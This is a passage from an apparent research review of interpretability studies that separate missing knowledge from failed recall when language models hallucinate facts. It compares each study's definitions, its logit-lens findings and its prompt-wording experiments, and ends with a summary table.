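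The team also generated ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions that had led to confident errors. At a moderate level of randomness, the right answer came up at most about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence about enrichment, because the prompt stays the same, so the hidden state at the name does too, and only the choice of output words varies. Changing the wording before the name would have been more useful, because it can change which attributes the model retrieves there.

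Published accuracies from before and after post-training contradict each other, so they don't show whether models lost access to facts they once recalled. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, but in another it rises on both sets of questions.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from model size. Gemma3-12B failed to encode 36% of the Wikipedia facts and Gemma3-4B 57%, even though the researchers chose the facts partly because small models were likely to have encoded them. If other models of similar size are comparable, the models that Huang and colleagues studied probably lack many facts about obscure subjects, and ALLaM-2-7B, which produced 72 of the 111 errors in Sadi and colleagues' sample, probably does too.

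The questions also differ, because SimpleQA and PopQA don't limit theirs to facts the model has probably learned. A model could therefore encode nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' collection and still have learned a much smaller share of the facts in either of these sets.

Sadi and colleagues' other two models are larger, so size is a weaker explanation for their 39 errors, none of which the model corrected when asked again. Selection may partly explain the lack of corrections. Qwen3.6-27B reasons before it answers, so its errors wouldn't include facts that reasoning could easily recover.

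The studies' definitions of a missing fact matter most. Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as missing only if the model can't produce it with the original text as a hint. Sadi and colleagues infer that it is missing when the model can't answer one reworded question. The same error could therefore count as failed recall in the first study and missing knowledge in the second. Nobody has applied the encoding test to the SimpleQA errors, so it isn't known how many would change category.

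There is fairly strong evidence that the large models store many facts that are hard for them to recall, at least among facts on Wikipedia. In small models, missing knowledge and failed recall both seem common. None of these three studies measured what information the models' hidden states contained at the last subject token.

### The same fact in different words

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, avoided the question of missing knowledge by choosing facts that Llama-2-7B-chat could produce. They rewrote facts from CounterFact as more than 30,000 prompts, with up to four wordings for each kind of fact, and looked for facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another.

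For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". The researchers count this as a hallucination, although it is closer to a refusal. In a hand-sorted sample of errors, only just over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant responses, some of which may have little to do with recalling facts.

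Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens at the last position of the prompt to check whether the right answer became the top-ranked token before the end of the network. For each kind of fact, they found the layer where the right answer ranked first most often, then averaged those shares over all kinds of fact. The average was 31% for wrong responses and 78% for correct ones. The right answer can rank first at different layers for different prompts, so the share of wrong responses in which it ranked first at some point could be higher than 31%.

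When the right answer ranks first partway through the network but a wrong answer then replaces it, the error arose after extraction. Jiang and colleagues found that MLP sublayers near the end tended to push the right answer down and the wrong one up. These cases aren't good examples of weak enrichment, because the model had already retrieved the answer and brought it to the last position.

The remaining cases are harder to classify because the model may never have added the answer to the subject's hidden state, or attention may not have extracted it. The team also set individual sublayer outputs to zero and found that those at the subject's position influenced the right answer much less when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. They suggest that the model may have processed the subject badly. This fits weak enrichment, but the influence would also be small if the subject's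 hidden state contained the answer and later layers didn't use it.

Comparing the prompts' wordings is one way to separate these explanations. All three wordings for a city's country start with the name of the city, as in "{city} is located in the country of" and "{city} is situated in the country of". Because words after a name can't affect its hidden state, the model loads the same information at the end of the name in each case. If the model answers correctly with one wording but not another, a difference in enrichment can't be the reason.

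Enrichment could still be equally weak in both, with one wording adding just enough support for the right country, but the difference must arise later. In the Isaac Barrow example, by contrast, different words come before the name, so the model could have loaded different information at the name. Sorting the errors by whether anything precedes the name would show how much of the effect could come from enrichment.

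Jiang and colleagues found only a weak link between errors and a subject's Wikipedia page views. But they excluded facts that the model never got right, which are likely to be the ones it never learned, so obscurity may still matter.

Calderon and colleagues also compared wordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This is compatible with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who looked specifically for facts that a model got right with one wording and wrong with another. Such changes can occur in both directions and cancel out, leaving the average accuracy the same.

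The studies are hard to compare directly because they use different definitions, and the percentages below don't all have the same denominator. Only Yu and colleagues measured what was missing at the last subject token.

| Study | What counts as missing | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | The model can't produce the fact even with the original text | 7% to 86% of facts not known without thinking | 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro (7%) and Gemma3-1B (86%) |
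| Sadi and colleagues | The model can't answer one reworded question | 98% of 111 selected errors | ALLaM-2-7B, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Huang and colleagues | The right answer ranks outside the top 100 where the answer begins | 35% and 19% of sampled confident errors on PopQA | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B |
| Jiang and colleagues | The right answer isn't the top token at the end of the prompt, in the best layer for that kind of fact | About 69% of wrong responses on facts the model can produce | Llama-2-7B-chat |
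| Yu and colleagues | The right answer never reaches the top 1% in MLP outputs at the last subject token | 22.1%, 30.2% and 67.3% of errors | Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J |
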